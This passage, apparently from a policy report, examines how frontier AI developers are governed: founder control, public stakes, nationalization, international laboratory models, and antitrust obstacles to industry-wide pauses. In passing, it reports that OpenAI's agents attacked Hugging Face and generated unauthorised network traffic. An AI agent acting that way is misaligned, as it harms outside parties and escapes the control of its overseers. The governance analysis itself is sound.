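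Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He points out that the business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals. He concluded in October that the company would not slow down alone. A month later Amodei announced that it was delaying its next training run, but the delay is only about six weeks, so it shows little about how much Anthropic would give up.

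### Founder control at Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading developers have no independent body with power over the board. Mark Zuckerberg has about three fifths of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Musk controls SpaceX, and through it xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

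Founder control can help safety, because a founder who cannot lose a shareholder vote can delay a profitable model and keep his job. But he can also release a dangerous model over everyone's objections, and nobody can vote him out for it. Founder control has not obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market.

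### Giving workers, users or the public a share of control

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* suggests other ways to structure a frontier developer. The organisation also ran the public constitution trial with Anthropic. The table lists the main options from *Shared Code*, with some added examples.

| Option | How it works | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Worker representation | Employees elect some directors, or a council of workers advises managers | Large German companies |
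| Employee voting shares | Employees' shares carry extra votes | Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm; Anthropic has an employee class that votes only on limited matters |
| Stakeholder council | Experts and members of the public advise the board, make some decisions or fill a board seat | Meta's Oversight Board comes closest, but it consists of appointed experts and covers only content |
| Evaluation jury | Specialists judge how serious a worrying test result is | No example at a frontier developer |
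| Purpose trust | A trust owns or controls the company for the sake of its mission | Patagonia, a clothing company; Anthropic's trust, in part |
| Golden share | An outside body can veto specified violations of the mission | Governments hold similar shares in some privatised companies |
| Cooperative | The organisations that use a shared service own it | The Associated Press; Visa in its early years |

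Most of these arrangements have worked somewhere, but usually for a different purpose. German law gives workers' representatives half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest companies, though the shareholders' side has the casting vote. Volkswagen had such a board when it cheated on emissions tests, so worker directors do not guarantee that a company will respect the public interest. The Collective Intelligence Project itself warns that employees may lack information and cannot always be relied on to put the public first when they stand to make a great deal of money, a concern that carries more weight since Anthropic's listing.

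Purpose trusts are easiest to create before investors acquire rights they would have to give up. Visa was a cooperative before it became an investor-owned company, which suggests that cooperatives don't always last. A golden share would probably add the most to Anthropic's present structure, since its holder could stop a particular release without first replacing directors. The holder would still need inside information and staff who could understand it. For the public to have a say, it would also need to be able to choose or remove the holder.

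### Who can say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, offer a practical test for all these structures. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for it if they fail to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company to answer three questions in public:

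1. Which people in the company can refuse to go ahead, and who is responsible for a decision to proceed?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI systems produce their successors too quickly for people to examine them?

A proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested. A company that has never tested such a mechanism should say so.

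OpenAI could partly answer the first question, because Kolter's committee has been able to halt releases since October 2025. It would also have to say how many decisions the committee has changed, and whether it had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic could name the two members of its board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, but it would have to explain what they can stop. The White House accord requires such committees but does not specify what they can stop.

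Rosenbacke and colleagues say that no laboratory has described who outside the company can stop anything it does. Kolter's committee is a partial exception because it belongs to the Foundation. However, its other members also sat on the company's board when the deal closed.

For the third question, they propose publishing two figures for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. The company would also say beforehand which checks it must finish before the next step. OpenAI's engineers, for example, took until July 2026 to understand the unauthorised traffic they had seen in May. A company that builds faster than it can investigate such signs will carry unresolved problems into its next model. A company could publish these figures without revealing how its models work, so doing so need not help competitors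 much.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue by analogy. They collected fifty older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But they chose the fifty themselves, and a list of well-known safeguards leaves out early rules that never developed further, so it cannot show how often a small voluntary rule grows into a strong one. They concede that the old mechanisms are "principles, not proof", and disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for this kind of decision review. Their questions are still useful, because a company that cannot answer them has a problem even if the historical argument is wrong.

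### Whether voluntary self-governance is legitimate

A company could answer all three questions well and still have no right to make the decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the FDA's regulation of medical devices, the EU AI Act and frontier developers' voluntary commitments. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements from political theory.

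Rost rated voluntary commitments worst, failing them on four of six criteria. They failed on legitimacy because companies write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results without any democratic mandate, and on resilience because nothing takes over if a company's own safety governance collapses. They also failed on accountability in Bovens's sense and on "non-domination", the philosopher Philip Pettit's requirement that nobody hold unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. Rost rated them as strained on the other two criteria, which concern whether anyone can correct the system and whether decisions happen at the right level of government.

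The most serious objection to relying on company charters is that they do not prevent domination. Even if Anthropic's founders and trustees made every decision wisely for the next ten years, other people would have no way to contest those decisions, and would be safe only as long as those in charge kept deciding wisely.

Rost's ratings are less reliable than they look in his table. He made all 36 himself, using a framework he had developed, and he acknowledges that another analyst might disagree about borderline cases. With only six cases, he cannot tell whether voluntary commitments fail because they are voluntary or because frontier models are hard to evaluate. Part of the verdict also follows from the definitions, since a company's promise to itself could hardly have a democratic mandate. Some of the evidence is also out of date. He found that nobody outside the companies could impose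 consequences, but California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and METR has staff inside Anthropic. These changes improve accountability much more than legitimacy.

Rost rated safety policies and public pledges but did not rate charters. OpenAI's charter would probably score somewhat better on his questions than those did, because two elected officials negotiated conditions and can go to court over them. Anthropic's charter would have a smaller advantage, because the company designed the trust and its founders could dissolve it with enough votes.

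Rost's most practical suggestion borrows from the FDA, which lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI agree in advance on changes it may later make without a new review. A frontier developer could do the same with its safety framework, and any change beyond the agreed limits would go to a regulator. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to involve someone outside the company to drop its pledge to pause.

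## Public ownership and publicly run AI laboratories

A company's charter lets its owners decide how accountable the company is to anyone else. If the public owned the company, or built frontier AI itself, it would have a claim to accountability that no founder could withdraw. "Public AI" can mean at least five things.

| Proposal | Who owns the developer | Who directs it | Who sees the work | Effect on the race |
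|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government equity stake | Private shareholders and the government | Its managers, unless the stake carries votes or board seats | The government, only if it has a director or a right to information | Goes on as before |
| Nationalization | The government | Officials, probably through the existing staff | Cleared officials and a few legislators | Ends at home if every developer is included; goes on abroad |
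| Public laboratory beside private ones | A government or public universities | Researchers or an appointed board | Potentially everyone | Gains a competitor, if the laboratory can keep up |
| Shared international laboratory ("CERN for AI") | The member states | A council of governments | The members, or everyone | Gains a competitor, unless members stop other work |
| Multinational company (the Intelsat model) | Governments, or companies they choose | A board whose votes follow investment | The investors, on agreed terms | Ends among the members only if they agree not to compete |

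### A 50 per cent public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on AI companies' equity, which they would pay in shares. The tax would cover firms with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue, including those that run data centres or make advanced robots. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a hostile but detailed reading of the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Firms with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI work within 90 days.

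A seven-member commission would hold the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. With half the votes, it could defeat any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one. The tax would apply to every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes.

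The commission would also put representatives on each company's board. These representatives would have to pursue goals such as public safety and worker welfare even when this cost the company money, and shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so. That is a much stronger duty than a public benefit charter imposes. Directors also see confidential papers, so the government could learn about models deployed internally.

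Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, supports the 50 per cent stake but told The New Republic (*A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*) that "we also need some control". His June platform, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), would have the public elect or appoint just over half the directors of every frontier developer, and would bar those directors from working for a major technology company afterwards. Elections would let voters remove directors, which no arrangement described so far allows, but they would also attract political spending. The New Republic notes that a political fund backed by the AI industry had just spent millions to keep the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act out of Congress.

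El-Sayed cites Norway, where the state owns 67 per cent of the energy company Equinor. He says Norway holds seats on the company's board, but the state keeps ministers and civil servants off it. The state influences the choice of directors and leaves business decisions to them. Norway is therefore a better precedent for public ownership than for the public control El-Sayed wants.

### Smaller and voluntary stakes

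President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake, but he wants companies to offer one. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman had been suggesting something similar to officials before Sanders made his proposal public. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values that stake at about $42.6 billion. It also reports that Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.

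In October Anthropic announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund of its own, and more if the company's value rises. The fund would donate to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), Anthropic would wholly own the fund, so the public would get money but no vote. Elon Musk replied by promising one share of SpaceX, which owns xAI, to "every kid in America". A share was then worth about $146, and Musk would still control SpaceX.

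### Why a dividend is not control

A share can give its owner money, votes and information, but a government can easily get one of these without the others, as happened in two recent government deals.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for about a tenth of the company. The stake gives the public no say in what Intel does. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel's statement that the government gets no board seat or rights to information, and will vote with Intel's board on most matters. The stake was worth roughly $41 billion by late October 2026, even after a sharp fall, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

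U.S. Steel is the opposite case. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, the US government demanded a golden share, which pays nothing but lets it appoint a director and veto some decisions. That September, the company announced it would close an Illinois steelworks with 800 workers, and the administration vetoed the closure. The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* welcomes the golden share as a flexible tool, but notes that the agreement behind it is not public and that courts cannot review the president's finding of a threat to national security. According to PublicSource, Trump or someone he chooses holds these powers while he is president, and two government departments take over after that. A similar share in an AI company would let the president veto releases without the hearings and written reasons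 in the FRONTIER Act.

The fund proposed in Sanders's bill might have to give up some control of the companies to make payments to the public. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. A 5 per cent payout on a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be about $6 each. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund might have to sell a twentieth of its shares every year to raise the cash, whatever the share price. After ten years its stake would have fallen from 50 per cent to about 30, so a commission that wanted to keep its votes would have to pay people less.

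The payments would also give people a financial reason to oppose a long safety pause. If a pause cut the fund's value by a tenth, everyone's next payment would fall by about $100. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reports that Senator Angus King of Maine sees a "built-in conflict of interest" for a government that regulates companies it partly owns. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) makes the same point about limits on the release of an OpenAI model. Sanders faces a similar conflict because he also wants to halt the construction of new data centres. When Perticone, in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, asked how that fitted with owning half the industry, the senator "appeared a bit stumped". Sanders could answer that his commission has to promote safety as well as financial solvency, but voters who depend on the payments may object if promoting safety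 reduces them.

An owner with a stake in every company, rather than just one, could tell them all to slow down. In the 2013 race model, teams cut safety because each minds losing to the others, but an owner of half of every American developer would not care which of them finished first. American Action Forum treats this shared control as a danger, since competition law generally forbids the same person to sit on the boards of rival firms. The bill bars the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, which might well rule out a joint slowdown. Sanders would have to add an exception for safety to get the main benefit of common ownership.

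The US government already has shares in 41 companies, according to the Cato Institute. CBS News reports in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that the government acquired them without congressional approval. Democrats are expected to investigate these deals when they take over Congress in January. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

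### Nationalization

If the government owned a developer outright, officials could decide what it trained and when it stopped. Dean Ball argued against this in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, which he wrote after Anthropic revealed Mythos and before he joined OpenAI. He accepts that models like Mythos are partly weapons, but says they are also products that could make the whole economy more productive, and he thinks a government agency would be bad at getting them widely adopted. Foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers, and a secret federal project might be unable to employ them. He also doubts that Americans who already dislike privately funded data centres would pay hundreds of billions of dollars in tax for public ones.

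The purchase would also be expensive. If a half stake in the companies covered by Sanders's bill is worth $7 trillion, buying them outright would cost $14 trillion, about twice what the federal government spends in a year. Buying only the frontier developers would cost much less, but investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, gave the best-known reply that year in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could protect a superhuman model's weights from a foreign intelligence service and that an elected president should have authority over a technology that could decide wars. He imagined the companies' staff continuing to do the work under an arrangement like the Pentagon's with its contractors, which would answer part of Ball's objection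 about talent. The wartime atomic bomb project also employed many foreign-born scientists, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, so the precedent supports both sides.

Supporters can also say that the public would receive the companies' revenue as well as pay their expenses. The two sides disagree about how much dynamism is desirable, and someone who fears that AI is moving too fast may count a slower, more bureaucratic developer as a gain. But Aschenbrenner wanted the project in order to beat China, and a government that had taken over its companies to win a race would be under great pressure to keep racing. Taking over only one company would be worse, because the government would then also want it to beat its domestic competitors.

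### Apertus and CalCompute

A public laboratory alongside the private ones would avoid most of these drawbacks. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want governments to build models and offer them free or at cost, much as they provide schools and roads. They expect a public model to set a standard of openness that companies would have to match. They also warn that it could be nationalistic or be used to oppress a country's own citizens.

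Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in more than 1,000 languages, and around 40 per cent of the data is not in English. Anyone can download the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, and use the model commercially. The developers left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even when an older copy was available.

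On six standard tests of language understanding, the larger version averaged 67.5 per cent, compared with 67.3 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released 14 months earlier. It was weaker at mathematics and programming, the skills that matter most for frontier AI.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations for the larger Apertus model. That is a sixteenth of the American legal threshold for frontier AI, and it is also below the lower European threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 80 times as many. The Swiss team used up to 4,096 chips at once, while xAI had about 200,000. Private developers have expanded greatly since then. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of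 computing power, thousands of times the cost of the Swiss supercomputer.

California's public project is at an earlier stage. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that benefits the public. A consortium of 14 academics, labour representatives and other experts is to report by 1 January 2027 with a plan for the cluster, which would preferably be housed at the University of California. These provisions take effect only if the state budget pays for them, and the law does not set the cluster's size. CalCompute would rent or lend computing power to researchers, so it would not be a frontier developer unless it also hired people to train a very large model.

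Neither project is likely to affect the race, but a public laboratory can be useful without leading the field. It trains people who understand how large models work and do not depend on a company for their salary, and regulators badly need such people. Apertus also lets outsiders study how training data shapes a model, which they cannot do with Claude or GPT. But public ownership has not given Swiss voters much say. Researchers chose the data and the design, and nobody asked a parliament or an assembly to approve those choices.

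A government that spent enough to reach the frontier would add another team to the race, which usually makes disaster more likely in the 2013 model of an AI race. It would also have to keep the weights of its most dangerous models private, so it could not be as open as Apertus.

### A CERN for AI

Several countries could share the cost of a public AI laboratory. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model. Its 1953 convention gives each member state one vote on the governing council. Contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total. The council can adopt a programme's budget only with a two-thirds majority of the members voting. The convention also requires CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available.

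The funding rule suits AI, since the main reason for countries to share hardware is that it is too expensive for one country alone. The ban on military work is also worth copying, but it would be harder to apply to AI because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, whereas a particle collider is of little use to an army. The publication rule would suit safety research, but applying it to model weights would be dangerous.

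Equal votes are the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI. CERN has 25 members, so if the United States joined a similar body, it would pay the most and have one vote in 26. Few American politicians would accept that while American companies lead the field. CERN is also slow and small by the standards of AI. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started up in 2008. CERN's members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, and Anthropic raised around 50 times that in one share sale.

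Without the United States, a CERN for AI would be one more competitor in the race to develop advanced AI, probably some way behind the leaders. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed ending the race by creating a single international laboratory and banning advanced AI development everywhere else. The ban would be harder to establish than the laboratory because it would require a treaty and inspectors. Whoever controlled the laboratory would also have no rival to check their power.

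### The Intelsat model

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, gave its strongest member more power. Eleven countries started it in 1964 under interim agreements. Each country named a telecommunications body, public or private, to invest in the system. The United States named Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, which held about 61 per cent of the shares and votes. Comsat could block any decision, but to pass important ones it also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes.

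The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced this dominance. Each investor's share, and therefore its vote on the board of governors, was based on its use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. A major decision needed the approval of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could by itself prevent a two-thirds majority, but it needed three other governors to block the second route.

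Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill have studied Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. Its voting rules fit AI better than CERN's, because the leading country has a reason to join and the others get more than they could build alone. Intelsat's interim agreements are also useful, because an AI project could not wait for a perfect constitution before starting. The members launched their first satellite in 1965 and spent years settling the permanent rules while the system was running.

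Intelsat's history gives less reason to think that a shared AI company would prevent a race. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Members who wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat about the economic harm it might do, but they could go ahead anyway, and in 1984 President Reagan decided to allow American competitors. An AI version would need a binding promise not to train rival models and a way to check that members kept it. A model would also be harder to share than a satellite, because a member could copy the weights, leave and run the model alone. The company would have to keep the weights in guarded data centres and give members access through a controlled service.

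By 2001, Intelsat had more than 140 members and became an ordinary private company.

### The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission

Public ownership does not guarantee accountability to the public, though its supporters often assume it does. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946, was entirely public. The army ran it, taxpayers spent about $2 billion on it, and it employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose, and only a few congressional leaders were told, in 1944. When Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into wasteful war spending, asked about the project's plants in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman received his first full briefing in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. That July, 70 of the project's scientists signed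 a petition urging him not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had first been offered terms and refused them. The petition did not reach him before the attack on Hiroshima.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy had an obvious justification, since the United States was at war and feared a German bomb. By Bovens's definition, the project was accountable to almost nobody except the elected president and a few of his advisers, because no forum outside the executive could question its managers.

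Congress tried to do better in peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the work to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also created a joint committee with nine members from each chamber, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee could question officials about classified work and write laws, and few committees in American history have had as much influence over an agency.

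The public still had little control. The committee did much of its work behind closed doors, and its members tended to share the commission's enthusiasm for nuclear technology. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to go ahead. Almost all of the argument took place in secret. Some of the secrecy protected only the commission. In an April 1947 memo that became public in the 1990s, one of its officials told colleagues not to release documents about experiments on human beings that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

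The commission also had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, the same conflict that King sees in a government stake in AI companies. Congress split up the commission in 1974, gave regulation to a separate agency, and abolished the joint committee three years later. A public AI laboratory would need that separation from the start. Its overseers should include people who have no stake in its success, and they should publish at least what they asked, what they decided and why.

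### Joining AI to military power

Nationalization would give control of superhuman AI models to a government that already controls the armed forces and the intelligence services, which is the arrangement Wiblin considers most dangerous. At present, AI companies and the government limit each other, because a company with a superhuman model has no soldiers or prisons, and a president has no such model to replace the people whose obedience he needs. The same worry applies, less strongly, to a golden share that the president holds personally.

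This argument doesn't show that private control is safe, because a company's leaders could also misuse such a model, and voters cannot remove them. A government can also get most of the same power by buying AI from private companies. But nationalization would remove some checks that exist under that arrangement, where a contractor can refuse an order or tell the press, and a rival can offer the next government something different.

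Wiblin would leave the states some of the power to stop AI companies, because California's government has no army to combine with that power. If Congress still wanted one federal procedure, he would let state attorneys general, as well as the Commerce Secretary, ask the court for an order, so that no single official could block action by doing nothing. Abdul for U.S. Senate's *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026) also lists "domestic authoritarianism prohibitions" among its 22 proposals. Davidson and colleagues want several parties to have access to the strongest systems, and for a public laboratory those parties could include Congress and the courts.

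Sanders's commission would somewhat limit the president's control over the companies, since he could choose members only from Congress's list. That protects the public only if he cannot dismiss them afterwards. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several supposedly independent agencies while they were still challenging their dismissals. A law that gave a commission control of AI would therefore need other safeguards, such as requiring a judge's approval before any order to use its models against people inside the country takes effect.

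## Agreements between companies and between states

A public laboratory that answered to a legislature or a private company that obeyed strict national rules would still have competitors abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company or country can slow itself but not the others. An agreement that bound all the leading developers would solve this problem if they kept to it.

### What an agreement on pace must contain

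An agreement to slow AI development needs a measurable limit, such as a maximum amount of computation for a training run or a minimum wait before a new model helps to build its successor. Nobody can enforce a promise to "go slower", because there is no way to tell when a company has broken it. A limit based on danger would fit the purpose better, but danger can't yet be measured reliably.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It then notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once the developers have dealt with the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Anthropic says a credible pause must also specify who settles disputes. It said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down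 or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

The less likely inspectors are to catch a breach, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. Suppose that secretly breaking the limit is worth $10 billion to a company, and inspectors would catch one breach in four. The penalty would have to exceed $40 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If inspectors caught four in five, the threshold would fall to $12.5 billion. A fine of $10 million a day, the maximum in the FRONTIER Act, would take almost 11 years to reach $40 billion. States usually face no fine for a breach, and the main penalty is that the other side stops complying too.

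The agreement also has to deal with newcomers. A contract between today's leading developers would not bind a company founded next year, but if those developers could decide whom to admit, they could use the agreement to keep competitors out. The fairest rule is probably a published threshold above which every developer has the same duties and the same vote. Only a law could impose those duties on a developer that refused to join.

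### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not call for one yet.

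The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Dean Ball. An early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* listed 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their staff. xAI was missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request, and by 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

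Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge was likely to collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz would also have liked stronger language, but thinks mild wording was needed to get so many signatures. The statement is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it does not specify the tools for doing so or who would decide to use them.

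Amodei was more specific in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer admits them, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
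3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says this does not mean halting training. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that worry him. Today's models do show those faults, and he believes even an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

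Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development. He had already said in July that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this could still use its best model internally to build the next one, which is one of Amodei's two main worries.

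Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive does little to protect outsiders such as Services Australia, which suffered a break-in even though it hadn't chosen the product. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later published a post on common standards. Such standards belong to Amodei's second step and are easier to agree on than a limit on the speed of development.

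None of these replies addressed who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to the industry regulating itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company he thinks is winning. A limit agreed among the leading companies could preserve their lead, even if they all proposed it in good faith.

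### When a slowdown becomes a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, a test known as the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, normally including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause in development by AI companies could look like one of these.

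Safety may not work as a defence. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI, since a catastrophe would harm people who had no part in any sale. But a company that relied on this argument could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages.

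The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to stop, one company's failed test still halts another's work. That arrangement is nevertheless easier to defend than a direct pact. A formal agreement with notifications, inspections and penalties is the most likely to work, but it is also the most likely to be illegal, because those features prove that the companies made an agreement.

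Lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. Clubic quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end and is lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect. Common standards also carry a risk. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had developed emissions technology together and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agree on a safety standard must remain free to exceed it.

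Within days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's renamed AI business). They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint rests on public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Similar statements do not prove an agreement, so the case may fail, but it shows that companies risk private lawsuits as well as government prosecution.

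By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The title quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that the companies want protection from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects similar views from other current and former officials. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. His argument is convincing for sharing warnings or test methods, but less so for limiting the pace of development, which existing guidance doesn't settle.

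### Legal ways to slow down together

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines several changes to the law. The table adds a route that already exists for other industries.

| Route | What it would allow | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines, or a Justice Department review of a particular plan | Companies learn in advance what the enforcers think | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
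| Amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Temporary, reviewable pauses after a defined safety trigger | Courts would still judge whether each pause was reasonable |
| An exemption like the one for cybersecurity threats | Exchange of information about dangerous models | Would not cover limits on pace |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | An agreement that the government approves and supervises | It must serve national defence |
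| A law that orders developers to pause | Whatever the law requires | Congress has to pass it |

The research act already covers much joint testing, and companies that register under it risk only single rather than triple damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses. A law ordering a pause would be the simplest solution, because companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring with each other.

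The government could use Section 708 without new legislation. It recently did so to let competing companies coordinate to keep American reactors supplied with nuclear fuel. The attorney general must first find that no approach less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose (Federal Register, 2026). Participants then have a limited defence against antitrust claims, and three federal agencies monitor what they do (Justice Department, 2026). A pacing agreement would be harder to justify because it would restrict supply, whereas the nuclear agreement protects it. The government would have to argue that national defence requires American companies to slow down.

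Publishing the agreement would help outsiders distinguish a safety measure from a cartel. They could see the limit it sets, its members, and the reason and end date for each pause. Customers and smaller developers could object before the government approved the agreement. Officials could attend the companies' meetings and end the agreement if its members abused it. Unlike a private pact, this arrangement would make the companies answer to somebody. A president could still use this supervision to favour certain companies, so a court should be able to review the president's decisions.

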